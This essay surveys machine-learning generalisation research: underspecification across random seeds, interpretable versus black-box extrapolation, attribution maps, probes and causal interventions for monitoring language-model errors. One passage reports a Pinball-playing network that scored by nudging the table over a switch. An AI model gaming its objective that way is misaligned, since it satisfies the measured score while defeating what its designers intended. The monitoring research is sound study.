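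One winter the owner installs heating, and it is 20 degrees inside and 0 outside. The model with *w* = 1 correctly predicts 20 degrees, the model with *w* = 0.5 predicts 10, and the model with *w* = 0 predicts 0. The predictions of two models with weights *w* and *w*′ differ by |*w* − *w*′| × |*x*₁ − *x*₂|, which is zero on all the old data and grows with the gap between the readings.

Which model the developer gets depends on chance, because training starts from two random weights, *a* for the inside reading and *b* for the outside one. The two inputs are always equal during training, so each adjustment changes both weights by the same amount and their difference stays at *a* − *b*. Training stops when the weights add up to 1, which leaves the inside reading with a weight of (1 + *a* − *b*)/2. Starting weights of 0.6 and −0.2 give the inside reading a final weight of 0.9, while −0.3 and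 0.5 give it 0.1. With the heating on, the first model predicts 18 degrees and the second predicts 2.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish this problem from the one with the scanner mark. If a shortcut beats the right rule on the training data, models trained on those data will tend to share the defect. When the problem is underspecified, the right rule is one of several that fit the training data equally well, and training picks among them arbitrarily, so identically trained models can fail in different ways. Correcting the shortcut by ignoring the scanner mark lowers accuracy at the first hospital from 90 to 80 per cent, whereas choosing the right weight for the warehouse does not lower accuracy on the old data.

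Simple, readable models can have this problem too. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and *D*, the number of days for which they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.2 with *D* = 10 and β = 1.1 with *D* = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. Yet the model predicts that about 15 per cent of the population will be infectious at the peak with the first pair, and about 0.4 per cent with the second. Epidemiologists choose between such pairs using other evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious.

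Another example comes from genetics, where researchers use linear models to predict a trait from a person's gene variants. Some variants nearly always occur together, so researchers keep one from each such cluster, and the choice hardly affects accuracy on the original data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict the pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants, with data from a mostly British population. The models performed about equally well on other British people, but their performance varied much more on a "non-British" group. A model's rank in the British group poorly predicted its rank in the non-British group, with a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

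The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to this abundance of equally good models in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe it as many different models performing similarly on one task.

The effect limits what anyone can learn by reading a model. An engineer who sees that a model gives the inside thermometer a weight of 0.9 knows what that model does, but another model that gives it a weight of 0.1 fits the data just as well. The weight is therefore no evidence about what warms the goods, and the engineer needs some knowledge of physics to prefer the first model. Reading the weight is still useful because it shows that there is a choice to make.

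### Networks that differ only in their random seed

To find out how much this matters in large networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training. The researchers then ran stress tests, which check a model on inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. Some tests used distorted versions of the ImageNet test images. Another used ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

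They did the same with 30 copies of a larger network that had first been trained on a much bigger collection of images. The copies shared this initial training and differed only in fine-tuning, which is further training on data for a specific task. The table gives the average accuracy in each group, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger network |
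|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied 24 times as much on pixelated ones. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 percentage points apart on pixelated images. The researchers found no clear correlation between the two scores, so a developer could not have used the ordinary test to pick the copies that did better on pixelated images.

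Training on broader data raised accuracy on every stress test and made the copies more alike on pixelated images. On images with altered contrast, however, the larger network's copies varied more than those of ResNet-50. More data therefore reduced errors but still did not fully determine how the trained networks behaved on altered images.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar behaviour when they fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

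Another network predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Its designers want it to rely on the patient's physiology, but the time of day and the choice of blood tests also carry information, because doctors order extra tests for patients who worry them. The researchers trained 15 versions, changing the seed and the type of network unit, then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and varied more between versions. When two versions differed only in their seed, most of the decisions that changed in one were about different patients or times from those that changed in the other.

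D'Amour and colleagues also trained a version without the time of day, and it did equally well on the ordinary test. The network therefore did not need this signal to do well on that test, and how heavily each copy relied on it depended partly on chance during training.

Language models can differ in their use of stereotypes for the same reason. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to decide whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate. On sentences that mention an occupation, some relied much more than others on the pronoun's gender. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and more accurate models did not have clearly stronger associations.

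### One-feature formulas against black boxes

When many rules fit the data, a preference for simple rules might make a model more likely to learn one that also works on new data. Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, tested this on nine data sets covering topics such as the melting points of compounds, the strength of concrete and the weight of fish. They compared random forests and neural networks with linear models that used a single input feature.

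They split each data set at random into training and test data to test interpolation. To test extrapolation, they also grouped similar cases in each data set into clusters and kept whole clusters out of the training data, so the models had to predict unfamiliar kinds of case.

The single feature came from an automatic search. A program raised the original inputs to various powers or took their logarithms, multiplied two to five of the results together, and repeated this 500,000 times for each split. It kept the product that correlated best with the correct answers in a separate set of validation cases. For the strength of concrete, one such product was

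$$\frac{\text{cement}^{1/2} \times \text{age}^{1/4}}{\text{fine aggregate}^{1/2} \times \text{water}^{3/2}}$$

An engineer can easily see that more cement and longer curing go with stronger concrete, and that doubling the water divides the feature by about 2.8. The linear model then needs only a slope and an intercept to predict strength from this feature.

Muckley and colleagues scored each model by dividing its typical error by the standard deviation of the correct answers. A score of 0 means no error, and a score of 1 is no better than always predicting the average correct answer across the test cases.

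| | One-feature linear models | Black boxes | Splits won by linear models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
| Extrapolation | 0.81 | 0.77 | about 40% |

The linear models had twice the median error of the black boxes in interpolation but only about 5 per cent more in extrapolation. The gap narrowed mostly because the black boxes' error more than doubled, to 0.77, which was not far below that of a constant guess. Neither type of model extrapolated well in the typical case.

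The linear models almost always performed best in extrapolation on two data sets, fish weight and the heat capacity of organic molecules. In both, the search had found features that correlated closely with the value being predicted across the whole data set. A fish's weight grows with a product of its dimensions, so a formula that captures this relationship still works for larger fish. A random forest predicts an average of training values, so it can never predict a weight greater than that of the heaviest fish in its training data.

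The study's result may not hold for larger data sets or tuned models. Its data sets had only 158 to 4,175 cases. The researchers used a software package's default settings for the black boxes, so the neural network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons. They defended this choice by arguing that tuning often improves interpolation but may worsen extrapolation. However, they did not test tuned models.

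The comparison also favoured the linear models in one respect. In the extrapolation tests, the program chose a feature using validation cases from clusters outside the training data, so the chosen formula had already worked on one unfamiliar group. The black boxes in the main comparison had no access to those cases. When Muckley and colleagues gave the black boxes the new feature as an extra input, these models extrapolated as well as before or better in most tests.

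On small scientific data sets, a black box's extra accuracy on a randomly chosen test set may largely disappear on new kinds of cases, so a chemist who gives up a readable formula for that accuracy may gain little. However, the study does not show that readable models extrapolate better.

### Correct orbits without a law of gravity

A wrong or limited rule can also produce almost perfect predictions. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets in the seventeenth century because he knew that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ of two bodies and the distance *r* between them:

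$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn something like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions, even in solar systems not in the training data.

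The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. A network that already worked with something like Newton's law should need few examples for this, but its predictions were poor. They next fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems to predict only the strength of the force, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

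$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses and positions as inputs gave the correct law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer behaved as if it had pieced together separate rules of thumb.

A similar pattern appeared in networks trained on the moves of Othello, a board game. These networks nearly always produced legal moves. When researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network seemed to encode only as much of the board as its original task required.

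Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the result on orbits partly to how the network's data were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, nothing in this encoding showed that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned the order of the intervals. Without an accurate representation of space, a network cannot reliably compute distances, on which the force of gravity depends.

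They trained new networks on simpler simulated orbits, using the coordinates themselves as inputs and adding noise to make the networks robust to small errors. The internal values of a network given 100 past positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, so it had learned something like Kepler's rule. A network given only the last two positions encoded the force almost perfectly instead.

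Transformers can represent a Newtonian force, but the network that did so most exactly predicted less accurately than the Keplerian network, which had a longer memory. The Keplerian network made smaller errors because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so a developer who chose by test score would have picked it. But if a collision knocked a planet into a new orbit, a method that fits one ellipse to all the past positions would predict wrongly, whereas a method based on the last two positions would need only two new ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that a model must learn the underlying law to predict cases radically unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

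### Subtraction by many partial rules

Language models that answer arithmetic problems correctly may also use a method other than the one taught in school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, chiefly Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They gave it short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the outputs of individual neurons with those from a different problem to see which neurons affected the answer.

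About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the score of every number in that range. Others responded to a number's last digit or to its remainder after division by a small number.

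Each such rule fits many numbers, but several together can identify one. Suppose a model is calculating 226 − 68. One neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, a second promotes results that end in 8, and a third promotes results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178. Of these, only 158, the correct answer, satisfies the third.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their program matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one rule of this sort. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems where that rule applied, and by less on other problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that removing such neurons ruins a model's arithmetic but leaves many of its other abilities comparatively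 unaffected.

On average, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, so a lack of rules did not explain its mistakes. But the neurons matching the problems it got wrong together gave slightly less support to the correct answer. Some neurons failed to respond to cases that their rule should have covered.

The small network that learned to add by rotation used one method for every pair of numbers. A rule for results between 150 and 180 does not apply to a result of 4,158, so a model that relies on such rules must learn new ones for larger numbers. The study has two limits. The four models treat a number such as 226 as one symbol, which makes it hard for them to work digit by digit as people do, and models that read single digits may use other methods. The researchers also asked for an immediate answer, so their results do not show what happens when a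 model writes out its working.

The model's arithmetic rules are correct within their limits, and together they usually give the right answer. But its correct answers would look the same as those from a model that used a general method, and a user who assumed it used one would expect too much of it on unfamiliar problems.

### When better test scores carry over

Despite these cases, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that test scores can still be a useful guide to new data. They compared more than 3,000 trained models, measuring each model's accuracy on test data from the training distribution and on shifted data, such as newly collected photographs, foggy images or satellite pictures from later years.

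On many of these shifts, models with higher accuracy on the original test data also had higher accuracy on the new data. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the original test set explained 99.7 per cent of the variation in accuracy on one newly collected set, after the researchers rescaled both. Logistic regression, nearest-neighbour methods, random forests and large neural networks all fell on the same line. Changing a model's size, the amount of training data or the length of training changed both accuracies but kept the model on that line.

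Accuracy still fell on the shifted data, but predictably. To explain how, Miller and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift moves the centres of the clouds closer together by a factor α, spreads each cloud by a factor γ, and adds a displacement in a random direction. For linear models, they proved that, approximately,

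$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on shifted data}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on test data})$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. With α/γ = 0.7, a model with a test accuracy of 90 per cent would score about 82 per cent on the shifted data, and a model with 99 per cent would score about 95. Both get worse, but the better model stays ahead.

This is consistent with the results from 50 copies of ResNet-50, because Miller and colleagues compared models of widely different accuracy. Height predicts weight fairly well among adults in general, but it can't predict who is heavier among people who are all 175 centimetres tall. Similarly, a test score can distinguish a poor model from a good one and still fail to distinguish between several good ones. The correlation also depends on the type of shift, and was much weaker for some artificial distortions.

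Miller and colleagues reported a serious exception to their own finding. They trained models to find tumours in images of tissue and tested them on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on images from the training hospitals were between about 50 per cent (chance) and 95 per cent accurate on images from the new one. Training on altered copies of the images reduced this variation but did not remove it. Much of the difference between the hospitals' images came from how they stain and photograph tissue.

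Later work found that models with better test scores sometimes do worse on shifted data (Teney, Oh and colleagues, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2022). A developer who selects by test score will then miss the models that do best on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proved that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can cause large errors in linear classifiers under a shift. It also found that accuracy on the test data and accuracy on the shifted data can then become negatively correlated. The pneumonia networks at Mount Sinai and the NIH followed this pattern when the two hospitals had unequal disease rates.

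A developer can't tell from the training data alone which pattern will hold on new data. A few hundred labelled cases from the place where people will use the model would often be enough to check.

### What broad training changes

Most of the failures described so far involve models trained for one task on one collection of data. Current language models learn from a large share of all published text, so fewer of the questions people ask them are unlike anything in their training. They also do more than recombine known answers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The community behind Lean, a language in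 which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Nobody had solved this problem before, so the proof cannot have been in the training data. Opaque models can therefore succeed on problems whose solutions they have not already seen.

Mathematics also has the advantage that software can check proofs, while most other uses of these models have no equivalent check. Lean rejects a proof with a faulty step, so a system can fail many times and still end with a correct result, and nobody needs to understand how the model found it. A doctor has no such program to check a diagnosis for a patient from an unfamiliar hospital. The proof is evidence that an opaque model working with a mathematician can reach far beyond known results, but not of how often an unchecked answer on unfamiliar data will be right.

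Broad training has not eliminated shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images, using pictures in which a misleading cue led to wrong answers. Fine-tuning two such models on many kinds of misleading cue raised their accuracy on kinds not included in that training, but lowered it on ordinary images, perhaps because the same cues had been helping there.

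### Which claims about generalisation survive

Some opaque models do generalise beyond their training data, and there is no good evidence that readable models generally do better when the data shift. Readable models do better on some small scientific data sets where a short formula matches the real relation. But the eye pressure models were linear and still transferred unpredictably. In Miller and colleagues' comparison, simple methods and networks lay on the same line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on shifted data, and the simple methods were usually less accurate on both.

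For any kind of model, a good score on data from one source does not establish which of several rules the model follows, and those rules may give different predictions on data from another source. The warehouse example proves this, and no amount of further data from the unheated building would show which rule the model follows.

Opacity makes the choice between rules harder to notice. An engineer can see a weight of 0.1 on the inside thermometer and ask what will happen when someone turns on the heating. Nobody can tell from the weights of 50 networks which ones will work well on pixelated images, so a developer has to think of pixelation and test for it.

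Retraining is a partial substitute that doesn't require anyone to guess the weakness or label new cases. A developer can train several copies with different seeds, run them on data from the new setting and count how often they disagree. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 25 per cent of ordinary images from the classes that also appear in ObjectNet, and on 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images. A rise of this size suggests that the training data didn't determine how a model should treat the new images. The method fails when all the copies have learned the same shortcut, because they will then give the same wrong answers.

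## Finding errors by examining a model's internal mechanisms

External tests can miss a shortcut, so researchers have also looked for signs of error in the model's own computation. Some methods only describe that computation, for instance by mapping the pixels that influenced an answer. Others change internal values to see what they affect, which gives stronger evidence but takes more work.

### Maps of influential inputs

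An attribution map gives each part of an input, such as each pixel, a score for its influence on the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one input rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides up the output itself. It works backwards from the output and splits the amount *R*ⱼ at each neuron among the inputs to that neuron, in proportion to their contributions *z*ᵢⱼ:

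$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

In the earlier two-neuron network for |*x*₁ − *x*₂|, only the first neuron is on at (3, 1). Its value of 2 consists of 3 from *x*₁ and −1 from *x*₂, so the relevance scores are 3 and −1, which add up to the output. The gradient scores are 1 and −1. At (1, 3) the second neuron is on instead, and *x*₂ gets the positive score under both methods, so a map that explains one input may not apply to another.

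*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used relevance maps to compare a neural network with an older type of image classifier. Both recognised horses accurately in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, but the older model's map highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. As with the scanner mark, test scores could not reveal that the model was relying on the tag.

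The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which greatly lowered the older model's score for "horse" but barely changed the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

They also mapped a network that played the video game Pinball better than people do. The maps did not highlight the flippers. The recordings showed that the network scored by nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch. Nudging a real machine this way would probably have ended the game.

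### Clustering the maps

Checking maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work:

1. Compute a map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, a method that looks for groups with strong similarities inside them and weak ones between them.
4. Use the numbers that the clustering produces (its eigenvalues) to judge whether the groups are clearly separate, and have a person inspect those that are.

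The procedure found four groups among the older model's horse pictures. In one group, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures, it relied on the tag.

It also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so the software padded the edges of the others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's predictions.

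Nobody had to suspect the padding in advance, which is a clear advantage over most external tests. But a person still has to recognise that a group of maps reflects a shortcut. The method probably works best for cues that stay in one place, such as a corner or an edge.

### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A saliency map can look convincing even when it has little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrawing the map each time. Maps made from the plain gradient changed, as they should, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. But the maps from two popular variants, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same, so a developer could not use them to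 find a fault in the weights.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels so that the network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

Relevance maps can also mislead, because their shape may come from the input rather than from what the network has learned. In the two-neuron example, the relevance scores of 3 and −1 equal the gradient multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that this is always true for a basic form of the method in networks of rectified linear units without added constants. If an image of a digit has a background of zeros, the background's scores are zero whatever the weights are, so even a random network's map outlines the digit. The researchers also mapped an image of a bird by multiplying gradient and input. After they randomised several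 layers, the bird's outline was still visible, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

This does not undermine the discovery of the horse tag, because cutting and pasting the tag confirmed it separately. Without such a check, a map can only help researchers decide where to look.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also drew a reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which argued that the results depend on the task. It used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. Each map then highlighted the object its network was trained to classify and looked different from a random network's map, and Guided Backpropagation passed the sanity check. The reply accepted the principle that nobody should debug a model with maps that don't depend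 on it.

High accuracy does not guarantee a reliable explanation. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) found that interpretations were generally no more stable when predictions were more accurate.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Explanations are most valuable when they reveal a shortcut that the user has not thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training images of hands, knees and dogs to see whether explanations would expose them. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty. The researchers counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding it to other images moved more than 85 per cent of them into the linked class.

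The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, a ranking of the training images that most influenced an answer, and TCAV, which measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user chooses. When the researchers knew about the tag and examined images that contained it, the maps highlighted it, but they also did so for models that did not use the tag. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. For dog breeds, gradient maps averaged 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that did not, so a highlighted tag was not evidence that a model relied on it.

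TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but it can test only concepts that somebody has thought of. Both TCAV and the maps had trouble with the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a model that relied on one was 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

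*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed the general conclusion. It proposed another way to compare explanations and argued that some explanations may reveal unsuspected shortcuts. The aeroplane padding is a real example. The disagreement may come partly from which images people examine. The 2022 measurements assumed that a user who doesn't know about the tag sees maps only for images without it, whereas clustering covers a whole collection, including the images that contain the shortcut.

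### Probes

A map is about the input. To find out what information a model holds internally, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal values. They record a list of these values, *a*, for many cases in which they know some property, and fit

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

which is the formula for a neuron in the digit network, with *p* as the estimated probability that the property is present. If the probe works on new cases, the internal values contain the information. The model may not use that information, however, and the probe may itself have learned a shortcut.

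In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether an item's price lay between two others, and trained a probe to predict whether the answer would be correct. They measured the probe by its AUC-ROC (the AUC used earlier for medical models), which here is the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75.

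AUC-ROC is better than accuracy for judging how well a monitor detects errors. When a model is right 96 per cent of the time, a monitor that approves every answer is also right 96 per cent of the time, but its AUC-ROC is only 0.5.

The probe had an AUC-ROC of 0.955 on prices in dollars. When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, the model's accuracy fell only from 96 to 91 per cent, but the probe's AUC-ROC fell to 0.627, making it nearly useless for monitoring the model.

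### Finding an internal variable by swapping values

Huang and colleagues suspected that monitors would last longer if they relied on values the model uses to reach its answer. To find such values, they needed an algorithm for the task. The algorithm for the price task has two intermediate variables, "above the lower limit" and "below the upper limit", and answers "yes" if both are true.

Suppose the limits are 5 and 10 dollars. An item at 7 dollars gets "yes", and one at 12 gets "no" because it is above the upper limit. The researchers run the model on both questions, copy part of its internal values from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. If that part holds the variable "below the upper limit", the answer should change from "yes" to "no".

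The answer for the 7-dollar item would change in the same way if the copied part held the final answer instead of the variable. A third item, at 3 dollars, can be used to check which it holds. The model also answers "no" for this item, but the price is below the upper limit. Copying the variable from this run should therefore leave the answer for the 7-dollar item at "yes", whereas copying the final answer would change it to "no".

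The variable may be spread over many neurons, so the researchers searched for suitable directions among the internal values. If *r* stands for the values in the first run and *s* for those in the second, the mixed values are

$$r' = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,r + Q^{\top}Q\,s$$

The table of numbers *Q* picks out the directions to copy, and everything else stays as it was in the first run. Training adjusts *Q* so that the model's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. The share of matches measures how well the researchers have located the variable. A high share is evidence, which a probe alone cannot provide, that the model uses something like this variable.

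### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses the located variable to judge answers to unfamiliar questions:

1. Collect *k* dollar questions that the model answered correctly.
2. Run the model on a new question, such as one in lira, and record the values in the chosen directions.
3. Copy these values into the run for each dollar question and let the model answer.
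4. Work out from the algorithm what each answer should now be.
5. Use the share of matches as a score for the answer to the new question:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} [\text{answer after swap } i = \text{answer from the algorithm}]$$

If the new item costs 12 lira and the upper limit is 10, copying the model's internal values for that item into its run on the 7-dollar item should change the answer from "yes" to "no". If the lira sign has disrupted the comparison inside the model, some of the dollar answers won't change, which is a reason to distrust the answer in lira.

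The researchers used five tasks to compare this method with the model's confidence and with probes. The model had to compare prices, pick out the name that occurs only once in a sentence, say which country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. The researchers altered each task in two ways that did not change how to solve it. The table gives the AUC-ROC for one version of each task, using the best of four confidence scores and a probe on the last token of the question.

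| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira instead of dollars | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese instead of American | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Countries: question in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Exam questions: a distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
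| Harry Potter: instructions reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered versions and improved AUC-ROC by an average of 13.84 per cent over the earlier methods.

Counterfactual simulation also performed more consistently as the model's answers got worse. In the country task, the model received two worked examples before each question. Its accuracy was 89 per cent with examples from Vietnam and 72 per cent with examples from Suriname. One confidence score fell from 0.903 to 0.693, while counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

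The main requirement is a known correct algorithm for the task. Anyone who can write the algorithm for comparing prices could run it instead of the language model. The method is more useful where researchers know the steps but not the answers. In the country task, the algorithm is only to retrieve the city's country and then write it down. For the exam questions, which range from law to algebra, the researchers knew little beyond the multiple-choice format. On the unaltered questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence.

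Some variables in early layers passed the swapping test, so they were well located, but they still predicted correctness poorly. This is probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. The method also takes a lot of computation, since checking one answer means running the model again for each comparison question. For this reason, the researchers did not apply it to a model with 70 billion parameters.

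### Signs that predict behaviour without causing it

Huang and colleagues argue that only values the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using only strings on which two rules agree. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires correct nesting, so no bracket can close before it opens. The string `(())` satisfies both rules, `(()` satisfies neither, and `())(` satisfies only the first.

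All the models were at least 99 per cent accurate on strings like those in training. On 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but wrong nesting, most followed one rule or the other. A few of the simplest models accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They did not do this on familiar strings, where it would have caused many errors, so no ordinary test would have revealed it. The researchers suspect that the models picked up this behaviour early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

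The team then examined the models' attention heads, which pass information between tokens. A head gives each earlier token a weight, and some heads gave clearly different weights to the places where the nesting rule was broken. Models whose heads did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones, so the researchers could use attention weights on familiar data to predict behaviour on unfamiliar data.

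To test whether the heads caused this behaviour, Li and colleagues forced all heads to weight the earlier tokens equally. In models where the heads always favoured the violations, accuracy measured by the nesting rule fell, as expected. But most models with informative heads had a different type of head, which favours violations or other positions depending on how the string ends. Equal weighting made these models follow the nesting rule more closely, even though the presence of such heads predicted that a model would follow it. Li and colleagues conjecture that these heads are side effects of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on new data.

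An analyst who trusted only interventions would have dismissed these heads as an explanation and missed a good predictor. However, the two studies addressed different questions. Huang and colleagues judged a single model's answers, while Li and colleagues compared hundreds of models whose behaviour on new data they could measure. A company with one large model has no such collection to compare, so it cannot learn in this way which patterns go with which rules.

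The intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but had large effects on the new ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A part that seems dispensable in tests on familiar data can therefore matter a great deal on other data.

### Web agents and olympiad problems

Most of these experiments used short tasks with a known solution. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tools to a language model that carries out tasks on live websites. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received a list of the actions possible on the page at every step, but in 32.6 per cent of 2,071 cases it invented an action that was not on the list. For instance, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into an unlisted search box, although it could have clicked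 a link labelled "Shop".

A probe could predict such inventions with an AUC of 0.80 before the model wrote any tokens. The researchers also tried steering, which shifts the model's internal values along a direction that a probe has found. With a probe from the point where the model begins to specify the page element, steering corrected 85 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones. At those rates, the number of invented actions per 1,000 would fall from 326 to about 96.

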